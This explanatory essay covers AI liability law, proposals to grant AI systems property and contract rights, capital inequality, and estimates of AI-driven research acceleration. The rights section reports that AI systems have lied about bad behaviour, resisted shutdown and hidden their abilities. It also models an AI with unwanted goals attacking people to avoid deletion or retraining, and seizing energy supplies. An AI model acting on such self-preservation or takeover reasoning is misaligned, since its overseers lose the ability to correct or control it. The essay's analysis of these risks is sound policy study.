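The European Union has come close to a general rule for software. Its revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Union, 2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, explicitly including software, without proof of carelessness. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, one day earlier than the original text stated, according to the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. Member states must bring their national laws into line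 by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Victims normally have to prove the defect, but courts must presume one if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence or the product obviously malfunctions in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect is likely. Manufacturers can try to rebut these presumptions, but they can't use contracts to escape liability to victims. Ball's proposal would partly allow them to do so.

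The directive still leaves out much of what worries Weil and Hanson. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim, so a company could not claim if an AI agent broke into its systems. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Manufacturers are also not liable if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, which may exclude the least understood failures of advanced AI.

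In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have gone further, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after the incidents with AI agents. When the European Parliament debated the question in October 2026, socialists and greens wanted to revive the proposal, while the centre-right replied that the existing AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). One Green member wants the new law to cover testing and development too. The product liability directive generally doesn't apply to a model that its developer has neither marketed nor put into service, even if the model breaks into other companies' systems during a test.

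## Whether AI systems should own property and make contracts

The law treats AI systems as property, so they cannot own money, make enforceable contracts or sue anyone. Liability rules therefore have to make a company or a person pay. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, propose giving sufficiently capable AI systems these three rights. They argue separately that this would speed up economic growth and make people safer. Both arguments concern systems that are about as capable as people and whose goals partly differ from those of their makers, and neither depends on whether the systems are conscious.

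### The growth argument

In the Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, Salib and Goldstein compare AI systems with serfs and other unfree workers. Unfree labour often made its owners rich, but they think it held back the wider economy in four ways:

- **Effort.** Workers who cannot keep what they earn do as little as possible.
- **Innovation.** They have no reason to invent anything, and their owners may resist inventions that make them less valuable.
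- **Allocation.** They cannot move to the work that pays best.
- **Accountability.** They cannot bind themselves by contract, and courts can reach them only through their owners.

The economists Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya estimate that the end of Russian serfdom raised industrial output by 39% to 86% and total output by nearly 18%. Salib and Goldstein add that East German energy workers were less than half as productive as West German ones, and that private plots on 3% of Soviet farmland grew 40% to 60% of the country's food. These two comparisons are weaker evidence about unfree labour because they also reflect central planning and the choice of crops. East Germans earned wages, and Soviet families used their plots for vegetables and livestock, which yield more per acre than grain.

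Rights for AI systems would also reduce people's share of total output. If AI systems consumed half of it, people would break even once output was twice what it would otherwise have been. That would take 73 years if rights raised growth from 5% to 6% a year, and 17 years if they raised it from 20% to 25%. The argument depends on a lasting rise in the growth rate, because a one-time gain of 18%, like the one from ending serfdom, would leave people with 59% of what they would have had.

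The point about effort also assumes that AI systems work harder when their earnings serve their own goals. A landlord could not choose what a serf wanted, but developers train AI systems to work hard at whatever task they receive, and current systems write software without pay. The Windfall Trust post replies that nobody knows how to remove unwanted goals reliably, and that current systems have lied about bad behaviour, resisted shutdown and hidden their abilities. It adds that surveillance and punishment are harder and more expensive with AI systems than with people. If so, paying AI systems would help more when developers have less control over them.

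Misallocation of labor may be a smaller problem with AIs than it was with serfs, because a developer can sell the same model's time to thousands of customers at once and see from their payments where it is most valuable. Salib and Goldstein fear that an AI Einstein might end up in customer service because it gets no wage offers from which to learn where it would be worth more. The example of OpenAI refusing to let its best models do research for Anthropic is more convincing, because a developer loses by helping a rival.

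Companies might also stop building systems they cannot own. Salib and Goldstein suggest giving developers a share of their creations' earnings. Suppose a system costs $3 billion to develop and will earn $10 billion above its running costs. A 40% share would make it worth building, but a 20% share would not. A larger share encourages development but leaves the system with less reason to work.

An AI system that owes part of its earnings to its maker is close to one of four legal positions that Hanson described in IEEE Spectrum. Depending on local politics, he wrote, machine workers might be:

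- illegal, but at work anyway;
- the property of their makers or owners;
- free, but renting their bodies and facing eviction if they do not pay;
- free, but in debt and facing repossession.

He thought a ban would fail without harsh worldwide enforcement, because cheap machine workers would be so valuable. He also thought that wages and capital owners' incomes would depend little on which position was most common. He did not explicitly say the same of growth, but his reasons for expecting faster growth do not involve legal status. Legal status might matter little because copying is cheap. If anyone can run another copy of a good worker, competition pushes a free copy's pay down to roughly the rent on its hardware. Most of the income then goes to the hardware's owner, as it would if the worker were property, and the worker gains little from extra effort.

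### The safety argument

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) begins with a company that discovers unwanted goals in one of its AI systems. The company gains by deleting or retraining the system, and the law supports its doing so. The system can pursue its goals only if it prevents this, so it has reason to resist, and people have reason to act before it does. The article models people and AI systems as two players. Each can leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently.

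| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for people. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

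A law against deleting AI systems would not reliably help. Suppose it forces people to give an obedient system part of the 5,000 they could otherwise take. The system needs more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to fighting. People must keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the system alone, which would tempt it to attack. They can divide 5,000 in a way that meets both conditions, but if a successful attack yields only 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division works. The AI might also expect people to break a promise that requires them to give up so much.

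A contract not to attack would fail too, because no court would be left to enforce it after an attack. Salib and Goldstein instead rely on ordinary trade, such as swapping computing time for a vaccine. In their example, an honest sale is worth 3 to each side, but a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5. If the seller can sue, cheating yields only 2, so both sides keep the deal.

A successful surprise attack brings 5,000 and a trade brings each side only 3, but an attacker can never trade again. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than the attack would bring.

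This calculation values distant gains as highly as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean more trades are needed, but this is true only if the discount rate is low enough. If each trade is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. With one trade a day, trade remains the better choice at discount rates of up to about 20% a year. With one trade a week, the limit is 3%. If millions of trades happened at once, as they might, the limit would be far higher.

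Cooperation in the model also depends on trade having no foreseeable end. If both sides could foresee a last trade, each would gain by attacking just before it. Each would expect this and attack earlier still, so cooperation would break down. An AI system that expects to stop needing people can foresee a last trade.

Trade does not remove the danger of mutual fear either, because, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. If future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is better only when the other side is more than 50% likely to trade. If it is worth 10,000, a likelihood of about 17% is enough. They therefore propose granting AI systems rights early, while the systems are too weak to be a threat, to show that people intend to cooperate.

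They support the model with evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is only weak evidence about AI, because neither group in these cases could expect to make the other unnecessary.

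Rights matter only for systems of moderate power, because people can switch off a weak system and can't threaten an overwhelmingly strong one. For a moderately powerful system, rights might delay a conflict just long enough for the AI to buy the means to win it. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. They would also deny these systems broad privacy and the right to copy themselves freely. Fines could enforce these restrictions, since a system that owns money can lose it. But limits on copying could weaken the growth argument, because the speed at which factories can make machine workers is one of Hanson's main reasons for expecting faster growth.

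Companies could also keep promises to AI systems without any new law. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an interview with Filan, Salib accepts that reputation supports much ordinary trade, but he thinks it works best in small groups that deal with one another repeatedly. He adds that under current law, an AI system's owner would own the money in its digital wallet and could take it at any time. Legal rights would be harder to take back, but they may also be hard to enact. *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses the same proposal and concedes that it looks risky and would probably be very unpopular.

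### What people could still sell

In this model, peace lasts only while people have something to sell. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply relied partly on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at every task.

Salib and Goldstein illustrate comparative advantage with Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty needs an hour and charges $300. Alice's half hour is worth $500, so she hires Betty. An AI system might likewise pay people to maintain its servers and use its own computing time for something more valuable.

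Comparative advantage guarantees a gain from trade but not a living wage. The most an AI system would pay for a job is the value of the computing time it would need to do the job itself. If a day's maintenance needs $200 of computing time, a technician can earn up to $200. If better software and cheaper chips reduce that to $2, the technician can earn at most $2. Both sides would still gain from a wage of $1 a day, but the technician could not live on it.

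Salib and Goldstein think a very capable AI could pay people generously for their work, because it would have extremely valuable uses for its own time. That is plausible if chips remain scarce. They accept that trade breaks down if the AI instead runs short of something people also need to survive, such as energy, because it would then do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

### Who receives the income if machines do the work

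People who cannot live on wages would need income from capital. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, ask who would own that capital. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth becomes more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think this process corrected itself in the past. Machines and workers complemented each other, so returns fell and wages rose as capital accumulated. Capital's share of income in developed countries has therefore mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. Once machines can replace workers, that correction disappears and capital's share approaches 100%.

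Labour's share of output can fall even if wages don't. If wages stay at $50,000 while output per person rises from $80,000 to $8 million, labour's share drops from about 60% to under 1%.

Income would then be at least as unequal as the ownership of capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares. The highest national figure recorded for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Many families' main asset is a house, which would gain little from automation because it does not help to make robots or computers.

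The gap could also keep widening. If capital earns 20% a year, and one family reinvests 80% of its income while another reinvests 40%, their fortunes grow by 16% and 8% a year. After 30 years, the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's would have grown more than eightfold. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is combining imported equipment with cheap labour.

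Trammell and Patel see a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital as essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. A capital tax would slow growth, because growth would depend on saving, and it would be hard to enforce in one country alone. Suppose two countries start with equal amounts of capital, and investors send all new investment to the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5% a year, that country will have twice as much capital as the other in around a decade. If capital earns 100%, this will happen within a year. Taxes on land and other natural resources avoid both problems, but those resources earn only about 5% of income.

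Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share of income could rise to 60% or 70% and stop there. It approaches 100% only if machines replace people perfectly, or if investment stays profitable however much capital there is. Rapid progress makes it harder for investment to stay profitable, because new machines quickly make old ones obsolete. If machines earn 40% a year, investors keep 10% when the machines lose 30% of their value, but only 2% when they lose 38%, which is below the 3% to 5% that Albrecht thinks savers require. He adds that while workers are still needed, a tax on capital would lower their wages by leaving them with fewer machines. These objections matter most before full automation. If robot factories could copy themselves within months, returns would far exceed the losses from obsolescence.

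Trammell and Patel also assume that people would own the machines. A reader commenting on their essay objects that AI systems would probably end up owning them, because they would understand new kinds of capital better than people do. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would make AI ownership legal. Trammell and Patel expect wealth to go to those who start rich, save patiently, take the right risks and can commit to a plan for generations. AI systems would start with nothing, but they could be very good at the rest. Salib and Goldstein would tax large fortunes whether people or AI systems own them. Taxing AI systems could be even harder than taxing rich people, because rich people often want to stay in their own country, while an AI system could run almost anywhere.

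## Can AI research speed itself up?

Whether AI research can speed itself up partly determines how soon people must settle questions of ownership and taxation. Researchers use the term "software intelligence explosion" for AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone, with computing hardware and the number of human researchers held fixed. This would be the fastest feedback loop in AI development, because a laboratory can copy an improved program to all its machines at once, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

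In the simplest model, where AI does all the research, such an explosion requires returns to research, r, above 1. The economy-wide explosion condition put software research exactly at this threshold, so a small difference in the estimate of r can determine whether the model produces an explosion.

### Estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. They use a measure called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the research effort behind it. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every nine months while research effort doubles every year, r is 1.33. Their estimates of r range from 1 to 4.

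Most other estimates are lower. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 follow-up used data on computer vision. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs in 2024, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied both language models and computer vision in 2025. The last column of the table shows how much the growth rate of efficiency would change each time cumulative research doubled, if AI did all the work and duplicated none of it.

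| Study | Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Change in growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | −11% |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | +15% |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | +20% |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | +85% |

After ten doublings of research, the growth rate would be four times as high at an r of 1.2 and nearly 500 times as high at 1.89. The ranges for chess and vision all include values above and below 1. Language models are the most relevant field and have the highest estimate, but that estimate describes research done by people. AI systems doing research might duplicate more or less work than people do.

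### Whether experiments need more hardware

Researchers test their ideas by training models, which requires chips. A million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, for instance by choosing their experiments more carefully. The answer depends on σ, which here is the elasticity of substitution between researchers and the computing power they use for research:

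- If σ is above 1, an explosion requires r above 1, as in the simple model.
- If σ equals 1, the threshold for r rises. When computing accounts for two thirds of research spending, which is Ho and Whitfill's estimate, r must exceed 3.
- If σ is below 1, an explosion happens only if ideas get easier to find as software improves (β below zero). Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion too.

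They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers during that time, so companies that could easily replace researchers with computing should have used far more of it per researcher. In the first version of the calculation, the four companies did, and σ is 2.58. At that value, halving the relative price of computing leads a company to use about six times as much of it per researcher.

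The second version counts large experiments instead of raw computing power. A test may need to be nearly as big as the latest model to reveal anything useful about it. The latest models have grown faster than the price of computing has fallen, so the cost of such an experiment has risen, and faster than researchers' pay. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing, as they would if researchers couldn't manage without the experiments. The estimated σ is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. With a σ of zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

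The data can't show which version is right. They contain only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used to train models, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The second result could be badly wrong if that ratio changed over time. If the first result were correct, adding the size of the latest models to the calculation should barely change σ, but it falls from 2.58 to about zero.

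The two sides mainly disagree about whether small experiments can replace large ones. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have made experiments cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them. In the second version, this does not help because developers use the same algorithms to build more powerful models, so a relevant experiment still takes up the same share of the chips. Chips would limit research less if AI systems became better than human researchers at predicting how a large model will behave from tests on much smaller ones.

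### Capability and efficiency

Current AI systems cannot do all the research, though the simple model assumes they can. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, drops this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He objects that the usual model treats enough weak researchers as equal to an excellent one. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

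His model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks and the amount of AI labour does not grow.

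Each kind of progress has its own returns, and both must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff at the leading laboratories:

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

These are continuous annual rates. They mean that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI do 60% of the work that people were still doing. If people still did half of the work, one doubling would reduce their share to 20% and the next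 to 8%.

He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to more computing power, which a software explosion would not have. After this correction, the share of work that only people can do shrinks at a rate of about 1.16 a year. The returns are lower when tasks depend more on one another (a lower σ), because the tasks left to people then hold research back more. With σ between research tasks at 0.61,

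capability returns = 1.16 / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The exact figure is 3.45, but its 95% range is 0.60 to 8.22, so it could be below 1. The estimate of 60% per doubling depends on how common long tasks are, and only 15 of the tasks he used took people more than four hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as AI improves.

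Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns exceed 1, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

The 49% figure depends on the ranges he chose, so he does not treat it as the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, because its returns are the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

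### Why efficiency is the main uncertainty

The 95% range for efficiency returns is 0.45 to 2.52. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

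Measurements of efficiency progress differ more than tenfold. Tadepalli combines four of them. Dividing each one by his figure for staff growth shows how much the result depends on which measurement is used.

| What the measurement covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
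| Computing needed to train a language model to a fixed standard | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to reach a fixed standard in image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Gains in language models that do not depend on scale | 9% | 0.10 |

He gives the first measurement half the weight and each of the others a sixth, because AI researchers need models that are cheap to run.

The last row comes from a study that retrained older types of model with and without specific improvements. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computing. If most progress works this way, past gains came partly from buying more hardware, and software research on a fixed stock of chips would have lower returns. The estimate of 0.10 is probably too low, though, because new discoveries of this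 kind could still raise efficiency at the scale laboratories have already reached.

The result also depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts staff, but if research effort also includes the computing used for experiments, it has grown at a rate of about 1.15, and the efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.80. He uses 1.15 as the top of his range for research growth. But his model leaves out experiments as a separate bottleneck, and the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second result could prevent an explosion even if both of his conditions hold.

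His model could also be too pessimistic. It would count an AI system that chose research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, although some forecasters expect this ability to drive an explosion. The model assumes that some tasks always remain with people, so it cannot describe fully automated research.

### How many researchers can work at once

Automation could create far more researchers than any project can use. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times.

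He calls whatever lets people or machines divide research, coordinate it and combine the results "parallelization technology". A simulator that lets engineers test many factory designs at once is one example, and software that coordinates a team of AI agents is another. In his model, research speed depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for using them together. There are three cases:

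1. If this technology improves at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual models are correct.
2. If it improves more slowly than that but still fast enough, an explosion happens later.
3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

In a simplified version of the model, the number of researchers who can usefully work at once grows as A^q, where A is software efficiency. Once this limit holds research back, growth accelerates only if q × r exceeds 1. At Tadepalli's central estimate of r, 1.07, q must exceed 0.93, so each doubling of efficiency would have to raise the useful number of researchers by at least 91%. If r were 3, a 26% rise would be enough.

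Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has such a limit. Many computations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones to finish, so extra chips can run more experiments but cannot shorten each one. Researchers must also learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. AI systems could do this much better than people, since copies can share code, records and everything they have learned. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain that would raise the limit but not remove it.

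Copies also tend to share biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers could train AI systems to vary more in how they think than people do, and each system could also become more intelligent. His argument therefore applies mainly to forecasts that rely on the number of AI researchers, where an r above 1 is still necessary but no longer sufficient.

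### How long each round takes

Each round of improvement also takes time. Ord's condition for a true singularity is that this generation time must shrink rapidly towards zero. Shrinking towards zero is not enough on its own. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. A hundred rounds take 5.2 years and a thousand take 7.5. The total grows without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many rounds are complete. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years.

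Capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if rounds of improvement shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. Adding the same fixed amount each round is then enough. If rounds are slower than that, capability stays finite at every date, even if each round multiplies it by an ever larger amount. Ord doubts that the time per round can get anywhere near zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and improving the main stage of training takes months. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

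His simplest example of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite is

dA/dt = A·log(A)

This could describe a group of A researchers in which each person's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of the group's size. Starting from 2, A reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and about 27 quadrillion after four. A eventually exceeds any exponential curve but remains finite at every date.

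Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion might go through several phases. Growth would accelerate as machines replaced people and shortened each round. Once the rounds could not get shorter, growth would settle at a much higher but steady exponential rate, and later slow near some limit on how good AI can be. This would still be an economic singularity in the looser sense if the rest of the economy kept up. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of AI progress every year, so ruling out a true singularity would not settle whether society could adapt in time.

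He also shows that measuring r over a limited period cannot settle the question. The simple model assumes that r stays constant as software advances. Without that assumption, r could be above 1 today and fall below it later, or the reverse.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on actual acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

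They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative versions of the analysis give between 1.1 and 2.9.

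The acceleration is smaller, 1.4-fold, when METR includes models from all developers. METR's two possible explanations are that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold.

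METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause.

Anthropic could remove confidential information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz, they included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR reported that it had seen no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. That finding is relevant to the dispute over experiments and hardware, but outsiders cannot check it. METR also wrote that much of the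 redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's statements changed within a few months. In a document published in August, it said that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that a private version of the document gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the company had passed that level. METR used figures from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

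Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's own research is a plausible cause. In early November the company told investors it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it already had. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

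None of this shows that r exceeds 1, because progress speeds up whenever AI makes researchers more productive, whatever the value of r. With fixed hardware and fully automated research, the acceleration would continue if r were 1.2 but eventually fade if r were 0.8. Anthropic's computing power and staff were not fixed during METR's study, so the observed acceleration does not test software feedback alone. Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but whether it will compound is disputed.

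Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but their projects may have sped up by much less. If writing code used to take half of a project's time and nothing else became faster, even instant coding would only double the project's speed. The eightfold figure is therefore compatible with METR's much lower estimate.

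### Experiments that could settle the question

Several of the disputed quantities can be measured. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. The results would show how large a group can get before its agents begin to duplicate work, and repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly that limit moves. Because every group would have the same time and starting point, the experiment would separate duplicated work from the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

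A similar experiment could test Whitfill and Wu's two results. A laboratory could give equally capable groups of agents different amounts of computing power and see whether adding agents makes up for having less of it. The laboratory would also have to check whether improvements found in small experiments still work in the largest models, since tests on NanoGPT alone cannot show whether frontier research needs frontier-sized tests.

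To show how quickly efficiency is improving, laboratories could publish how much computing each new model needs to match its predecessor's scores, and the research effort behind it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* ranks better data on this rate as the most valuable step. Public prices are a poor substitute because they also reflect cheaper hardware and companies' pricing decisions. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

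The most direct test would keep hardware and human staff fixed while successive AI systems did the research. If each doubling of efficiency took less time than the last, r would be above 1 over the range tested. A laboratory could run this experiment on a small share of its chips without slowing its other work, but it would have to keep improvements found elsewhere in the company out of the experiment. The test would also need to run for several doublings, because the first gains might come from easy improvements that people had overlooked.

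## Why growth models disagree by decades

Even an exact measurement of r for software would leave most of the economy uncertain. Output becomes infinite within six years in Davidson and colleagues' simulation, while growth is 2.5% a year in 2075 in Jones and Tonetti's past-patterns scenario. Both models include tasks, ideas that get harder to find, and output that funds more research, so the gap comes from their parameter values and from how automation spreads.

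Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a third model, which users can run online with their own assumptions. It measures AI inputs in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in software.

| | Davidson and colleagues | Jones and Tonetti | *GATE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ between tasks | 1 | 0.3 | Chosen by the user |
| Idea difficulty (β) | Software 1, chips 0.2, other technology 3.1 | 3 for all ideas | Separate for software and chips; other technology does not improve |
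| Automated at the start | All software research, 5% of other work | 81% of tasks in 2023, counting all machines | Whatever current effective compute allows |
| How automation advances | Fixed by assumption | Firms switch a task when a machine becomes cheaper | More training compute opens more tasks |
| Result | Infinite output within six years | 2.5% growth in 2075, or infinite income before 2060 if all machines improve like computers | A different path for each set of assumptions |

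The 5% and the 81% measure different things. Davidson and colleagues count the work people do today that AI takes over. Jones and Tonetti count every machine, including tractors and paint-spraying robots, against a fixed list of tasks that people once did by hand.

### What GATE adds

*GATE* simulates paths for growth, consumption, investment and automation. Investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. Training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute left for running AI determines how many digital workers do them. Higher output then pays for more investment. Growth can accelerate, but scarce land or resources, limits on energy and the cost of expanding quickly can slow it.

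Unlike Jones and Tonetti, who fix investment at 20% of output, Epoch AI has an imaginary planner choose how much to save. In the standard version, the planner knows in advance what AI will be able to do and invests to maximize the total value of people's consumption. Real investors know less and do not receive all the benefits of research. Epoch AI offers optional settings to account for both problems, and expects uncertainty to moderate investment and automation.

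Epoch AI also lists several simplifications in *GATE*. The model leaves out the supply of data and treats all progress in algorithms as one quantity. Its list of tasks never changes, and it does not distinguish physical from mental work. It assumes that displaced workers either all move smoothly into the remaining jobs or all leave the workforce. *GATE* is therefore much more useful for finding out which assumptions produce explosive growth than for choosing between those assumptions.

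### The two largest differences

The first is σ. Suppose AI does work that accounts for 13% of costs, the threshold for an explosion in Davidson and colleagues' model, and the AI workforce then grows a thousandfold. If σ is 1, output rises about 2.5-fold. If σ is 0.3 and AI takes over no new tasks, output rises 6%, and even an infinite AI workforce would add no more than that.

The second difference is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti apply Bloom's economy-wide figure, a β of 3, to all research. If all three fields of research in Davidson and colleagues' condition had that β, the sum under full automation would fall from 7.54 to 2.22, and the threshold would rise from 13% to 45%. Their six-year simulation would not explode, because its sum would fall from 1.33 to 0.43.

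However, this comparison exaggerates the gap. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a 1% increase in the stock of ideas makes machines 4.13% better, so doubling research effort eventually produces about 1.4 doublings of machine productivity, or 3.3 in the computer-like scenario. In the other model, it produces 6 doublings for software and chips together. The two groups' estimates of how fast machines improve therefore differ by a factor of two to four, even though their values of β for chips differ fifteenfold.

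### How fast automation must spread

Davidson and colleagues extend their model to values of σ below 1. They find that the explosion returns if AI's share of tasks rises fast enough. A simplified case with a fixed number of human workers shows how fast that is. Let q be the number of tasks people do for each task AI does. The condition is

rate at which q falls ≥ (1 − σ) × growth rate of the AI workforce

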